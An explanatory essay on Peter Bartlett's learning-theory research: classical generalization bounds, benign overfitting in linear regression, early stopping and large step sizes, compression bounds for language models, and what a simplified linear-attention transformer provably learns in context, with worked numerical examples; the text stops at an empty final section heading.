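# Peter Bartlett on what learning theory can and cannot explain about large language models

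## Bartlett's lectures and the theory they start from

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of generalization, or how well a trained model performs on data outside its training set. Its classical results work best for models that are simple relative to the amount of data. Deep learning seems to break that pattern, because neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, generalize well anyway. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, are neural networks of this kind. Peter Bartlett, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is among the theorists trying to explain why they work. With various co-authors, he has proved results about generalization, about how a simplified transformer (the network design behind language models) learns a task from its prompt, and about how error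 falls as models grow. The proofs concern simplified problems and don't settle how far the results apply to real language models.

Bartlett is Professor of the Graduate School at Berkeley and Principal Scientist at Google DeepMind, according to the biography in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *SMRI Seminars 2025* (2025). He is also machine learning research director at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing and co-author, with Martin Anthony, of *Neural Network Learning: Theoretical Foundations*. Since 2020 he has directed the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning, a group of eleven researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. The US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation gave it $10 million over five years. The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep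 Learning* describes three hypotheses behind the group's agenda: that having more weights than the data seem to require makes training easier, that networks can fit their training data exactly and still generalize because the training algorithm tends to find certain solutions, and that having many layers (depth) lets a network build complex functions out of simple ones.

### What the lectures claim

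Bartlett's main claim, that deep learning works in ways we don't yet understand, has been fairly stable since at least 2019. In *Machine Learning* (2019), the slides for a talk on 2 November, he described deep learning to date as "an era of craftsmanship". He wrote that practitioners had stumbled on methods that contradict established statistical wisdom, and that there were "huge gaps in our understanding" of them. When the collaboration won its grant, BigDATAwire's *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project* (2020) quoted him crediting the field's success to people who find ways to make the technology work, and adding that "there are many things we don't understand about how and why these systems work."

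Bartlett gave his fullest general statement in a public lecture, *The Science of Modern Machine Learning*, at Calvin Laboratory in Berkeley on 13 November 2024. He wrote in the abstract that deep learning methods "seem to achieve their outstanding performance through different mechanisms" than the ones that statistics, optimization theory and classical learning theory describe (Bartlett, 2024). He gave two examples. Simple gradient methods find excellent solutions to nonconvex problems, where the error surface can have many valleys and a downhill search might in principle get stuck in a bad one. Networks also predict well "without any explicit effort to control model complexity".

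In 2025 the lectures narrowed to optimization, particularly how large a step the training algorithm should take. *Gradient Optimization Methods* (Bartlett, 2025), given at the University of Waterloo on 6 May, reviewed results on steps so large that the training error oscillates as it falls. Bartlett returned to the subject in *Benefits of instability in gradient optimization methods* (2025), at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and again in Sydney on 10 December. The subtitle of an undated Simons Foundation video, also called *Gradient Optimization Methods*, mentions both the bias of gradient methods towards certain solutions and the benefits of stopping them early. In *Modern machine learning methods*, the Rosenblatt lecture at San Diego on 11 May 2026, Bartlett (2026) brought together the advantages of large steps, the solutions that gradient methods favour,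 and the conditions under which those solutions can overfit their training data and still predict well.

The word "seem" appears in both the 2024 and the 2026 abstracts, and it matters because nobody has proved that large networks succeed by non-classical mechanisms. The claim is supported by the observation that real networks often fit noisy data exactly and still predict well, and by theorems about much simpler systems. Few people in the field would dispute the weaker point that the theory is incomplete. In the workshop report *Mathematical Foundations of Machine Learning*, Bartlett, Butucea and Schmidt-Hieber wrote of "wide agreement that a mathematical theory for deep learning is missing". Lecturers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison went further in course slides from 2025, saying that traditional learning theory does not explain generalization in modern networks and predicts too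 little to guide their design.

The lectures offer much less on language models. The public written record consists of abstracts, some slides and the papers behind them, and none of the abstracts from 2024 to 2026 discusses language models or learning from a prompt. By contrast, Andrea Montanari of Stanford, a close colleague and member of the collaboration, opened a 2025 lecture, *The Mathematics of Large Machine Learning Models*, by listing among the field's major discoveries that machines can learn language and can learn from examples during conversations. Spencer Frei, a former postdoctoral fellow of Bartlett and the Berkeley statistician Bin Yu, lectured on his joint transformer work with Bartlett in *Learning linear models in-context with transformers*. Bartlett's writing on language models is therefore in co-authored papers, and belongs to all the authors.

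The Sydney lecture was part of a six-week programme that the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* (2025) describes as an attempt to apply mathematics to how neural networks learn and to the downside risks of adopting them quickly. Bartlett's abstract is about step sizes. His participation suggests that the organisers saw the work as relevant to safety, but it does not reveal his own view of AI risk either.

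### The classical account

The theory that Bartlett contrasts with deep learning starts from the question of when error on the training data is a reliable guide to error on new data.

A spam filter's training error is the fraction of the n training emails that it labels wrongly, and its test error is the probability that it mislabels a new email from the same source. If someone chooses the filter before looking at the data, the two numbers will be close, because the training error is an average over n independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality, which appears in the course slides *Final exam review*, bounds the difference between them. The chance that an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by ε or more, in a given direction, is at most exp(−2nε²).

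But a training algorithm uses the data to choose the filter. It searches through many filters and keeps the one with the lowest training error, which may be low by luck. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, any particular person has about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten heads, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%.

The classical remedy is to require that no predictor in the class looks much better in training than it really is. With N predictors, the chance that at least one looks better than it is by ε or more is at most N times the chance for a single predictor, or N·exp(−2nε²). Call the acceptable chance of failure δ, set the two equal and solve for ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

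test error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Suppose there are a million candidate filters and 10,000 training emails, and δ is 0.05. Then ln N is 13.8, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, and the square root is 0.029. With 95% confidence, a filter with a training error of 5% has a test error of at most 7.9%, however the algorithm found it. The margin depends on the number of filters only through its logarithm, so a trillion filters would widen it only to 0.039.

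The formula gives nothing useful for a neural network. A network with a million weights, tiny by current standards, has 2^16,000,000 possible settings if each weight takes up 16 bits, so ln N is about 11 million. With 10,000 examples the margin is about 23.5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 555 million examples, or roughly 555 per weight.

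Counting predictors is the crudest way to measure complexity, so this is not yet a fair case against classical theory. Jingfeng Wu, a Berkeley researcher and frequent co-author of Bartlett's, sums up the general pattern in *A Statistical View Implicit Regularization* (2025) as test error ≤ training error + complexity/n, where "complexity" can stand for many things. In later slides, Wu (2026) cites a paper that Bartlett presented at NeurIPS in 1996, in which he argued that the size of the weights matters more for generalization than the size of the network. By that measure, an enormous network with small weights can count as simple. Bartlett therefore helped show that a large number of weights does not by itself put a network outside classical theory.

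Noise is the harder problem. Suppose that 10% of all emails, old and new, are mislabeled at random. No filter can then have a test error below 10%. A network that reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, has a training error of zero, so the gap between its two errors is at least ten percentage points. Any valid margin for a class that contains this network must be at least that wide, whatever measure of complexity is used to calculate it. In his 2019 slides, Bartlett concluded that anyone who wants to rely on a guarantee for the whole class (uniform convergence) should not push the training error far below the lowest achievable test error. He also quoted older statistical advice that predictors which pass through every data point are "unlikely to predict future data well at all". Deep networks often pass through every data point and still predict well, which is the puzzle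 of benign overfitting.

The classical argument, as Mikhail Belkin sets it out in *From Classical Statistics to Modern ML*, has two requirements. Training error must approximate test error for every predictor in the class, and the class must contain a predictor close to the best possible one. If both hold, the predictor with the lowest training error is nearly as good as the best. A bigger class makes the second requirement easier to meet but the first one harder. Classical practice largely consists of looking for the right compromise between them, which deep learning appears not to need.

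### From language models to linear regression

Developers build a language model mainly through pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss on each prediction is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39; at one half, it is about 0.69. The average loss on text not used in training serves as the test error. Pretraining also produces abilities that the training objective doesn't specify, such as in-context learning, in which a model performs a new task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025)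 describes this ability as taking models far beyond next-token prediction.

Proving things about this process directly is very hard, so theorists study stylized models, which are simplified learning problems whose behaviour they can work out exactly or almost exactly. Bartlett's favourite is linear regression. An input x is a list of numbers, and the response y is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. The learner has to estimate the unknown true weights θ* from n examples.

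The natural measure of success is excess risk: the expected squared error of the learner's estimate θ̂ on new data, minus that of the best linear predictor. Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings*, writes it as

excess risk = (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The eigenvalues of Σ, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, form its spectrum. Each eigenvalue measures how much the inputs vary along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the formula multiplies the squared mistake in each direction by the eigenvalue for that direction. Say there are two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the learner is off by 0.5 in both. The mistake in the strong direction adds 0.25 to the excess risk; the same mistake in the weak direction adds 0.0025. A learner can be badly wrong about the weak directions at almost no cost, and much of Bartlett's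 later work depends on this fact.

Least squares picks the weights that minimize the squared error on the training data. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many sets of weights typically fit the data perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm, the length of the weight vector. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared error, a constant μ times the squared norm. This multiplies the least-squares coefficient in each direction by λ/(λ + μ), where λ is now the eigenvalue in the training sample. The coefficients therefore shrink most in the directions about which the data carry the least information. If μ is 0.01, a direction with eigenvalue 1 keeps 99% of its coefficient and a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 keeps half.

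Gradient descent can produce a similar result. It starts from initial weights, often zero, and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the training error, with the step size η setting how far they move. For least squares, in the usual scaling, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the solution by 1 − ηλ in a direction with eigenvalue λ. After ten steps with η = 0.5, the algorithm has covered 99.9% of the distance where λ is 1 and about 5% where λ is 0.01. Stopping there leaves the weights almost unchanged in the weak direction, although the objective contains no penalty. This tendency of the algorithm to produce some solutions rather than others is called implicit regularization.

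The same factor explains why step sizes are traditionally kept small. If η is greater than 2/λ₁, each step in the strongest direction overshoots by more than the last and the algorithm diverges. In *Towards a Less Conservative Theory of Machine Learning*, Wu writes that classical theory requires small steps for stability and explicit regularization to control complexity. The large steps in Bartlett's 2025 lectures are used with logistic loss, a measure of error for classification, where the algorithm can oscillate for a while without then diverging.

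Wu (2025), in *Gradient Descent Dominates Ridge*, calls least squares a "clean proxy" for the puzzle of why simple gradient methods generalize. The phrase is apt if we remember that a proxy is only a stand-in. A theorem about linear regression can show that a mechanism is possible and identify the quantity that controls it, often the spectrum. Whether the mechanism operates in a language model has to be checked empirically. Some features of language models also have no counterpart in linear regression. A linear predictor has no layers, for example, so theorems about it cannot test the collaboration's hypothesis about depth.

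## Why models that fit noise can still predict well

Bartlett's suggestion that deep learning works by a different mechanism rests on four premises: classical guarantees need some control over a predictor's complexity, large networks can fit noisy training data exactly, the people who train them often do nothing explicit to limit complexity, and the networks still predict well. If all four are true, something other than the classical compromise between fit and complexity must be keeping the test error down.

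The evidence that networks can fit noise and still predict well comes from experiments, especially one in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on partly mislabeled pictures. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) report in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* that the networks reached essentially zero training loss and still gave "respectable" predictions at significant levels of label noise. Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that theorists have studied perfect fits to clean data for decades. A predictor that fits clean data perfectly may simply have found the right rule. Good predictions are more surprising when the data are noisy, because a perfect fit then absorbs errors into the predictor's weights, and those errors ought to show up in its predictions.

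### Where the noise goes

Bartlett and colleagues looked for an explanation in linear regression with more weights than examples. They asked when the minimum-norm solution, which fits the data perfectly, has an excess risk close to zero. The answer depends on the spectrum. Set aside the k largest eigenvalues and define two "effective ranks" for the rest:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1}  and  R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

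Both are ways of counting the remaining directions. If there are m of them with equal eigenvalues, both ranks equal m; if one eigenvalue dwarfs the others, both are close to 1. The smaller rank, r, determines where the important directions end and the minor ones begin. The dividing line k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant above 1 that the theorem leaves unspecified. The larger rank, R, taken at k*, measures how much room the minor directions offer for noise. If the noise has variance σ², it adds to the excess risk, up to constant factors,

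σ² × (k*/n + n/R).

This is both an upper and a lower bound, so the theorem shows when overfitting does harm and when it doesn't. If k* is more than a certain fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a fixed fraction of σ².

Take 100 examples and five important directions. With 10,000 minor directions of equal eigenvalue, the bracket is 5/100 + 100/10,000, or 0.06. With only 200 it is 5/100 + 100/200, or 0.55. Ignoring constants, the noise costs the first predictor about 6% of σ² and the second about 55%, although both fit every training example perfectly. (The second figure assumes that b is no more than 2. If b is larger, 200 directions are too few for a dividing line to exist, and the theorem again puts the excess risk at a fixed fraction of σ² or more.)

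The 0.05 is the usual error from estimating five weights from 100 noisy examples. The other term depends on the geometry of high-dimensional space, where the minor parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular. To reproduce the noise in one training example, the learner can add a small multiple of that example's minor part to the weights, which barely changes its predictions for the other 99. It fits all the noise with 100 such corrections. The minor part of a new input is nearly perpendicular to all of them, so each correction shifts the new prediction by only about 1/√m of the noise it fitted, where m is the number of minor directions. The shifts have random signs, so their variances add up to 100σ²/m, which is 0.01σ² with 10,000 minor directions and 0.5σ² with 200.

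Min-norm fitting also distorts the true weights, and the bound on this distortion is small only if the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the largest, is small compared with n. The minor directions must therefore be very numerous but have little total variance. Few infinite spectra meet both conditions. Eigenvalues that follow a power law, i^(−a) with a above 1, fall too quickly, whereas 1/(i ln²(i+1)) falls just slowly enough. More spectra work when the data are finite-dimensional. Even a spectrum that decays exponentially works if the same small variance is added to every direction, provided that the number of directions grows faster than n and the added variance is not exponentially small.

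It is uncertain how far this explains real networks. The proof requires a predictor that is linear in its weights and inputs whose components are independent after rescaling. Very wide networks can behave almost linearly during training, but Bartlett and colleagues concede that the independence condition fails even there, and they call the extension to deep networks an important open problem. They have proved that fitting noise can be harmless, but nobody has shown that this is why image classifiers tolerate mislabeled pictures.

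### Regularization without a penalty

The theorem concerns the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent finds in linear regression if the weights start at zero. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights always remain such a combination, and the minimum-norm solution is the only perfect fit with that form. This implicit regularization weakens the premise that nothing limits complexity, because gradient descent imposes a limit that isn't in the objective.

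Stopping early makes the effect stronger. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025), Wu, Bartlett and colleagues compared early-stopped gradient descent with ridge regression, matching t steps of size η to a ridge penalty of 1/(ηt). They proved that on every problem in a broad class, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time has an excess risk at most a constant factor times that of ridge. But on some problems, ridge's excess risk is larger by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size n, even with the best possible penalty.

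In the earlier example, a ridge penalty of 0.01 removed 1% of the coefficient in the strong direction and half of the coefficient in the weak one. The matching run of gradient descent, 200 steps of size 0.5, removes a fraction 0.5²⁰⁰ of the strong coefficient, which is effectively nothing, and about 37% of the weak one. The theorem assumes that a linear model is correct, the signal is not too large relative to the noise, and the inputs have the same independence property as in the benign overfitting result.

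Wu and colleagues also considered stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, which is closer to how developers train language models. Neither this one-pass method nor ordinary gradient descent is always better. In one construction, the data have a single useful direction and at least n² much weaker ones, where n is the number of examples. The excess risk of ordinary gradient descent is then at least of order n^(−0.2), however long it runs, while that of the one-pass method is at most of order (log n)/n. For 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, those are about 0.16 and 0.0009. The weak directions that can make noise harmless also act together like a ridge penalty that ordinary gradient descent cannot remove, and this penalty shrinks the useful coefficient. On spectra that fall fast and smoothly, including power laws, benign overfitting cannot occur, but ordinary gradient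 descent is never worse than the one-pass method by more than a constant factor.

All of this uses squared error, but language models train on log loss, for which fitting noise exactly can be disastrous. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues studied the two-outcome version of log loss on noisy labels in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025). With more weights than examples, a linear rule can classify all the training data correctly. Gradient descent can then keep reducing the training loss by making the weights larger, so they grow forever and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. Some of those confident predictions will be wrong on new data. The loss is 4.6 if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 1%, and 20.7 if that probability was one in a billion.

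They proved that the expected loss on new data goes to infinity if training runs to convergence. If training stops at the right moment, the loss approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. For many such problems, any predictor that fits every label also needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. The right moment depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so the theorem describes an ideally tuned procedure and doesn't give a practical stopping rule. It still shows that overfitting can be benign under one measure of error and very harmful under another.

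### What large steps achieve

The step-size theorems behind Bartlett's recent lectures are mostly about the speed of training. They cover logistic regression on separable data, where some linear rule classifies every training example correctly with margin γ.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, proved that a constant step of any size eventually brings the loss down. A large step η can make the loss oscillate at first, but once η is large relative to the sample, the oscillation ends within a number of steps proportional to η. The loss then falls steadily, to about 1/(ηt) after t more steps. Choosing η in proportion to the total number of steps T therefore gives a final loss of about 1/T², leaving aside logarithmic factors. On a simple two-example dataset, a constant step that never makes the loss rise cannot reduce it faster than 1/T.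 Taking ten times as many steps there would cut the loss about a hundredfold if η is increased in proportion, but at best tenfold if the step is kept small enough that the loss never rises.

In *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025), which Bartlett co-authored, Zhang, Wu and colleagues let the step size grow as the loss falls. After 1/γ² steps, or 100 when γ is 0.1, the average of the weights so far has a loss of at most exp(−γ²η/4), which a large enough η makes as small as one likes. They also proved that no method of the same general type can find a separating rule on every dataset in fewer than about 1/γ² steps. The perceptron, an algorithm with a guarantee from 1962, already achieved that number. For logistic regression with a ridge penalty, *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that large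 steps reduce the number of steps needed from about κ to about √κ, where κ measures how unevenly the error surface curves.

These theorems justify a practice that was inadvisable under the older optimization theory. They explain little about why models that fit noise can predict well, because they concern data that a linear rule can already fit. Wu and colleagues left open which solution the algorithm tends to reach with very large steps, but noted that standard uniform-convergence theory can still guarantee generalization once the training error is low.

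### Do older bounds already explain it?

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University thinks that the puzzle was never as deep as it looked. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts that some classical measures fail, notably those that penalize a class of predictors for being able to fit random labels. But other frameworks of similar age judge the predictor that training actually found. In the simplest, one assigns each predictor h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, and for errors between 0 and 1,

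test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If N predictors share the weight equally, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln N, which gives the classical bound again. If simpler predictors get more weight, a huge class doesn't loosen the bound as long as training ends on a simple predictor. Compressed file size can serve as a measure of simplicity. If the million-weight network that had a useless margin of 23.5 compresses to 1,000 bits after training, its margin falls to about 0.19. Wilson cites a real example, a bound of 16.6% on the error of an image classifier with millions of weights.

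Wilson's intuition is that a flexible model needs only a soft preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with heavier penalties on its higher powers. It finds a simple curve when the data are simple, but it also fits pure noise. He sees the linear regression theorem of Bartlett and colleagues as further support for his view, since it shows that benign overfitting isn't unique to neural networks.

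Much of this is right, but the two sides use "benign overfitting" differently. Wilson means the ability to fit noise combined with good generalization on structured data. Bartlett and his co-authors use the term more strictly, for a predictor that fits noisy data exactly and is still close to the best possible. The older bounds handle the first far better than the second. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random. A predictor that reproduces every label must contain the information in the noise, about 0.47 bits per example, so on average ln(1/P(h)) is at least 0.325n whatever the prior. The margin is then at least √(0.325/2), or about 40%. A sharper version of the bound, for predictors with zero training error, only lowers this to about 28%. Both figures are better than guessing, but neither is low enough to show that the true error is close to 10%.

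Bartlett and Long proved a related limit on excess-risk bounds that are calculated from only the predictor, the number of examples n and the acceptable chance of failure. Their result covers bounds that hold for every distribution in a broad class (roughly, those with no heavier tails than a standard normal distribution) and do not worsen sharply when the sample grows by up to a factor of two. For any such bound, there are well-behaved distributions on which the minimum-norm linear predictor has, with high probability, an excess risk of at most a constant over √n, yet for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

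The proof compares two situations. In the first, all inputs come from a finite pool about twice the size of the training set, so new inputs often repeat training inputs and the predictor reproduces their noise. In the second, inputs never repeat, and the noise is harmless. Averaging the responses of repeated examples leaves the minimum-norm predictor unchanged, and the training data in the two situations then look statistically identical. A bound calculated from the predictor and the sample size must therefore be large enough for the first situation, which makes it much too large for the second.

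The theorem does not apply to bounds that use knowledge of the spectrum, as the benign overfitting theorem does. Strictly, it does not cover Wilson's bounds either, which also use the training error. It applies only to minimum-norm linear predictors, so it leaves open what one can prove about a language model that never fits its training text exactly.

### Bounds for language models, and whether they overfit at all

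*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) proves a generalization bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. This ratio is crucial because it means the training examples outnumber the weights.

Their complexity term C is roughly the number of bits per weight, times ln 2, divided by the number of tokens per weight. In their illustration, 3 bits per weight are enough to store the model with little loss of quality, which makes C about one ninth. The vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so a model that guesses uniformly has a loss of about 11 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). The margin has four parts:

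| Part of the margin | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C times the loss from uniform guessing | 1.2 |
| Allowance for how much the loss varies between tokens | 0.03 |
| Cost of keeping any single loss from being enormous | 0.5 |
| Loss from storing the weights in fewer bits | 0.1 |

The total is about 1.8, so with a training loss of about 2, the bound guarantees a test loss of at most 3.8. These losses correspond to a geometric average probability for the correct token of about 1 in 7 in training and at least about 1 in 45 on new tokens. The guarantee is loose, but it is still far better than the 1 in 50,000 from guessing.

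Finzi and colleagues then evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of openly available models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, storing them at 4 bits per weight. They dropped the largest model because it did not compress properly. For the others, the bound and the training loss both improved with size, but the largest part of the margin stayed constant because it depends on the ratio of weights to tokens. A separate estimate suggests that the information a model takes in from its data grows only as about the square root of its size, which would make C shrink too. That method gives a worse bound than counting bits at Pythia's sizes, but should give a better one above around 20 to 30 billion weights.

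The guarantee applies only to a compressed and slightly smoothed version of the model. It compares the loss on the tokens that occurred with the expected loss if each token were drawn again after the same preceding text. It doesn't cover wholly new documents or the quality of the text the model writes.

Benign overfitting is a doubtful explanation for pretraining, because the model sees much of the text only once or a few times and doesn't fit it exactly. A training loss of 2 nats is far from zero. The same opening words can lead to many continuations, and a good model spreads its probability over them instead of reproducing the one that occurred. During a single pass, the model predicts each new batch before it updates on it, so apart from duplicated text, the running training loss already measures performance on unseen data. Finzi and colleagues note that the measured gap between training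 and test loss is extremely small when developers make few passes. Wilson observes that many language models don't have more weights than data.

The argument for a non-classical mechanism is therefore stronger for image classifiers trained until they fit a noisy dataset than for language model pretraining. It could become relevant to language models when developers make many passes over a small dataset, for instance in fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). But the results on logistic loss suggest that fitting noisy text exactly would make a model's probabilities less accurate.

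When a model trains on its data in a single pass, the harder question is why the training loss gets so low, and a bound on the gap between training and test loss cannot explain that. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They infer from the shape of the training curve that large models are simple relative to their data, but they cannot explain why.

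## What a simplified transformer provably learns from its prompt

Bounds on next-token loss do not cover in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists four English words with their Finnish translations and then a fifth English word, a language model will usually supply the fifth translation, and it can do the same with Hungarian. Training makes lasting changes to the weights, but a prompt changes only the intermediate numbers that the network computes from it. So if the model learns anything from the examples, it must do so through a fixed computation that training produced beforehand.

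In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on prompts made of regression data, and the networks' predictions were close to those of least squares. Other researchers then chose weights by hand that make a transformer carry out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. This proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that training does find suitable weights for a transformer with a single simplified layer.

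### The rule that training finds

Each prompt in their model is a small regression problem with its own random list w of d true weights, so memorizing the weights from earlier prompts doesn't help. The prompt contains N inputs x₁, …, x_N, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix S, and their noiseless labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ. It also contains one more input drawn the same way, the query x, whose label is withheld. The prompt is written as a matrix E with N + 1 columns. Each of the first N columns holds an input with its label underneath, and the last holds the query with a zero in place of its label.

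The network is one layer of linear self-attention. In an ordinary attention layer, each column receives a weighted sum of information from the columns of the prompt, and the weights depend on how well pairs of columns match. A function called the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear self-attention uses the raw scores instead, and its output is

E + P E (Eᵀ Q E) / N,

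where P and Q are the matrices that training adjusts. The entries of EᵀQE are the scores, and P determines what each column contributes. The prediction is the bottom-right entry of the output, where the query's label was missing.

Training minimizes the expected squared error over an unlimited supply of prompts. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The problem is nonconvex because the prediction multiplies entries of P by entries of Q. They proved that gradient flow still reaches a global minimum if the initial weights are small enough and have a particular balanced form. From that start, the squared size of the error's gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the difference between the current error and the lowest possible error, so training cannot converge anywhere else.

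Given a test prompt with M examples, the trained layer predicts

ŷ = xᵀ G⁻¹ × (the average of yᵢxᵢ over the M examples), with G = (1 + 1/N) S + (tr S / N) I.

Here tr S is the sum of the eigenvalues of S, and I is the identity matrix. Each example contributes its label multiplied by xᵢᵀG⁻¹x, a score for how well its input matches the query. The formula also describes one step of gradient descent on the prompt's squared error, starting from zero weights, with the matrix G⁻¹ as the step size.

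Least squares has almost the same formula, but in place of G it uses the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, the covariance of the inputs in the prompt itself. The trained layer cannot compute the inverse of that matrix, so it uses a fixed inverse learned from its training prompts. If the prompts are long and the inputs come from the same distribution as in training, the two matrices are nearly equal.

If the inputs have five independent components of variance 1, then S = I and tr S = 5, and training on prompts of 20 examples gives G = (1 + 1/20 + 5/20) I = 1.3 I. In a very long test prompt, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches the true weights, so the layer predicts 1/1.3, or 77%, of the true value. Shrinking predictions by this factor is best for 20-example prompts, where the average is still a rough estimate, but the layer applies the same factor even when a longer prompt makes it unnecessary. The formula gives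 a mean squared error of 23% of the label variance with 20 test examples and about 5% with infinitely many. Least squares predicts these noiseless labels exactly once it has five examples.

Longer training prompts help. With N = 200, G is only 1.03 I. In general, the excess error falls roughly as 1/M + 1/N², so lengthening the test prompt alone never removes it.

### Which changes the rule tolerates

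If every input in the test prompt, including the query, doubles while the true weights stay the same, the labels double as well. The average of yᵢxᵢ then quadruples, and the layer predicts 4/1.3, or about 3.1, times the true value. If the inputs halve instead, it predicts about 19% of the true value. Least squares stays correct in both cases because it recalculates the covariance from the prompt. The layer's predictions can therefore resemble those of least squares on familiar data even though the layer uses a different algorithm.

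Other changes do less harm than covariate shift, which is a change in the distribution of the inputs between training and use. With long enough prompts, the layer still does nearly as well as the best linear predictor when the labels are noisy, come from unusual true weights or depend on the inputs nonlinearly. The query can also come from a different distribution than the examples if the test prompt is long. With a short prompt, such a query can get a bad prediction. For example, when S = I, a query perpendicular to all the examples always gets a prediction of zero.

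Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that when the input distribution varies during training, gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, but the resulting layer still fails to handle covariate shift. If each component's variance is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average prediction tends to one third of the true value, however long the prompts are. No single fixed matrix suits every covariance, so better training data cannot solve the problem for this architecture.

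Larger networks handle changes in the input distribution better. The three authors also trained transformers with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on 20-dimensional regression prompts. Networks trained on only one input distribution could handle prompts with varied covariances, provided the variances were not too large. They failed when the covariance was multiplied by 4, which is equivalent to doubling the inputs, as in the example above. Networks trained on varied covariances did better, but they too fell short of least squares when the factor was 9. Error spiked for all the networks on prompts longer than those in training. The authors guess that this happened because the positional encodings, the weights that mark each place in the prompt, had never been trained for the later places.

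### How many tasks, and what the MLP adds

The convergence proof assumes infinitely many training tasks. In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023), Wu, Zou, Bartlett and colleagues asked how many are enough. They simplified the layer further so that training only has to find the d × d step-size matrix, which makes the problem convex. The tasks' true weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the labels are noisy, and stochastic gradient descent uses each task once.

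Ignoring logarithmic factors, having too few tasks adds at most about D/T to the excess risk, where T is the number of tasks and D is an effective dimension that gives little weight to directions in which the data hardly vary. In the worst case D equals d², where d is the input dimension, so for 100-dimensional inputs the bound is useful only with well over 10,000 tasks. If each eigenvalue is half the one before, the bound depends on the length of the prompts but not on d. As with benign overfitting, the spectrum can matter much more than the number of weights.

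Wu and colleagues compared the trained layer with ridge regression using an ideal penalty, the best possible method for these problems. The layer matches it up to a constant factor if the test prompts are about as long as the training prompts and the signal is not too strong relative to the noise. The signal is too strong in the noiseless example above, where the one-step rule had an error of 23% and least squares had none. Prompt length matters because the ideal penalty depends on the number of examples, while the layer's penalty is fixed. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i² and the training prompts are 100 times as long as the test prompts, the layer's excess risk is about ten times that of ridge, ignoring constants.

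In both papers the true weights are centred on zero, so the tasks have no common answer for a model to learn in advance. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, centred them on a nonzero vector β and proved that linear attention alone then has an extra error, which grows with the square of β's size and shrinks only in proportion to 1/M. A standard transformer follows the attention layer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each column separately. Adding an MLP, even a linear one, removes the extra error. The best such block starts from β instead of zero and takes one gradient step to fit the prompt.

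The three authors checked this on six-layer GPT-2-style networks, with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 noiseless examples per prompt. When every component of β was 10, the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without them. When β was zero, the loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without them. The theorem about the best block does not prove that training finds it. Their convergence proof covers only a simpler model, written directly as a gradient step with an adjustable starting point.

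### Limited tasks, more layers and softmax

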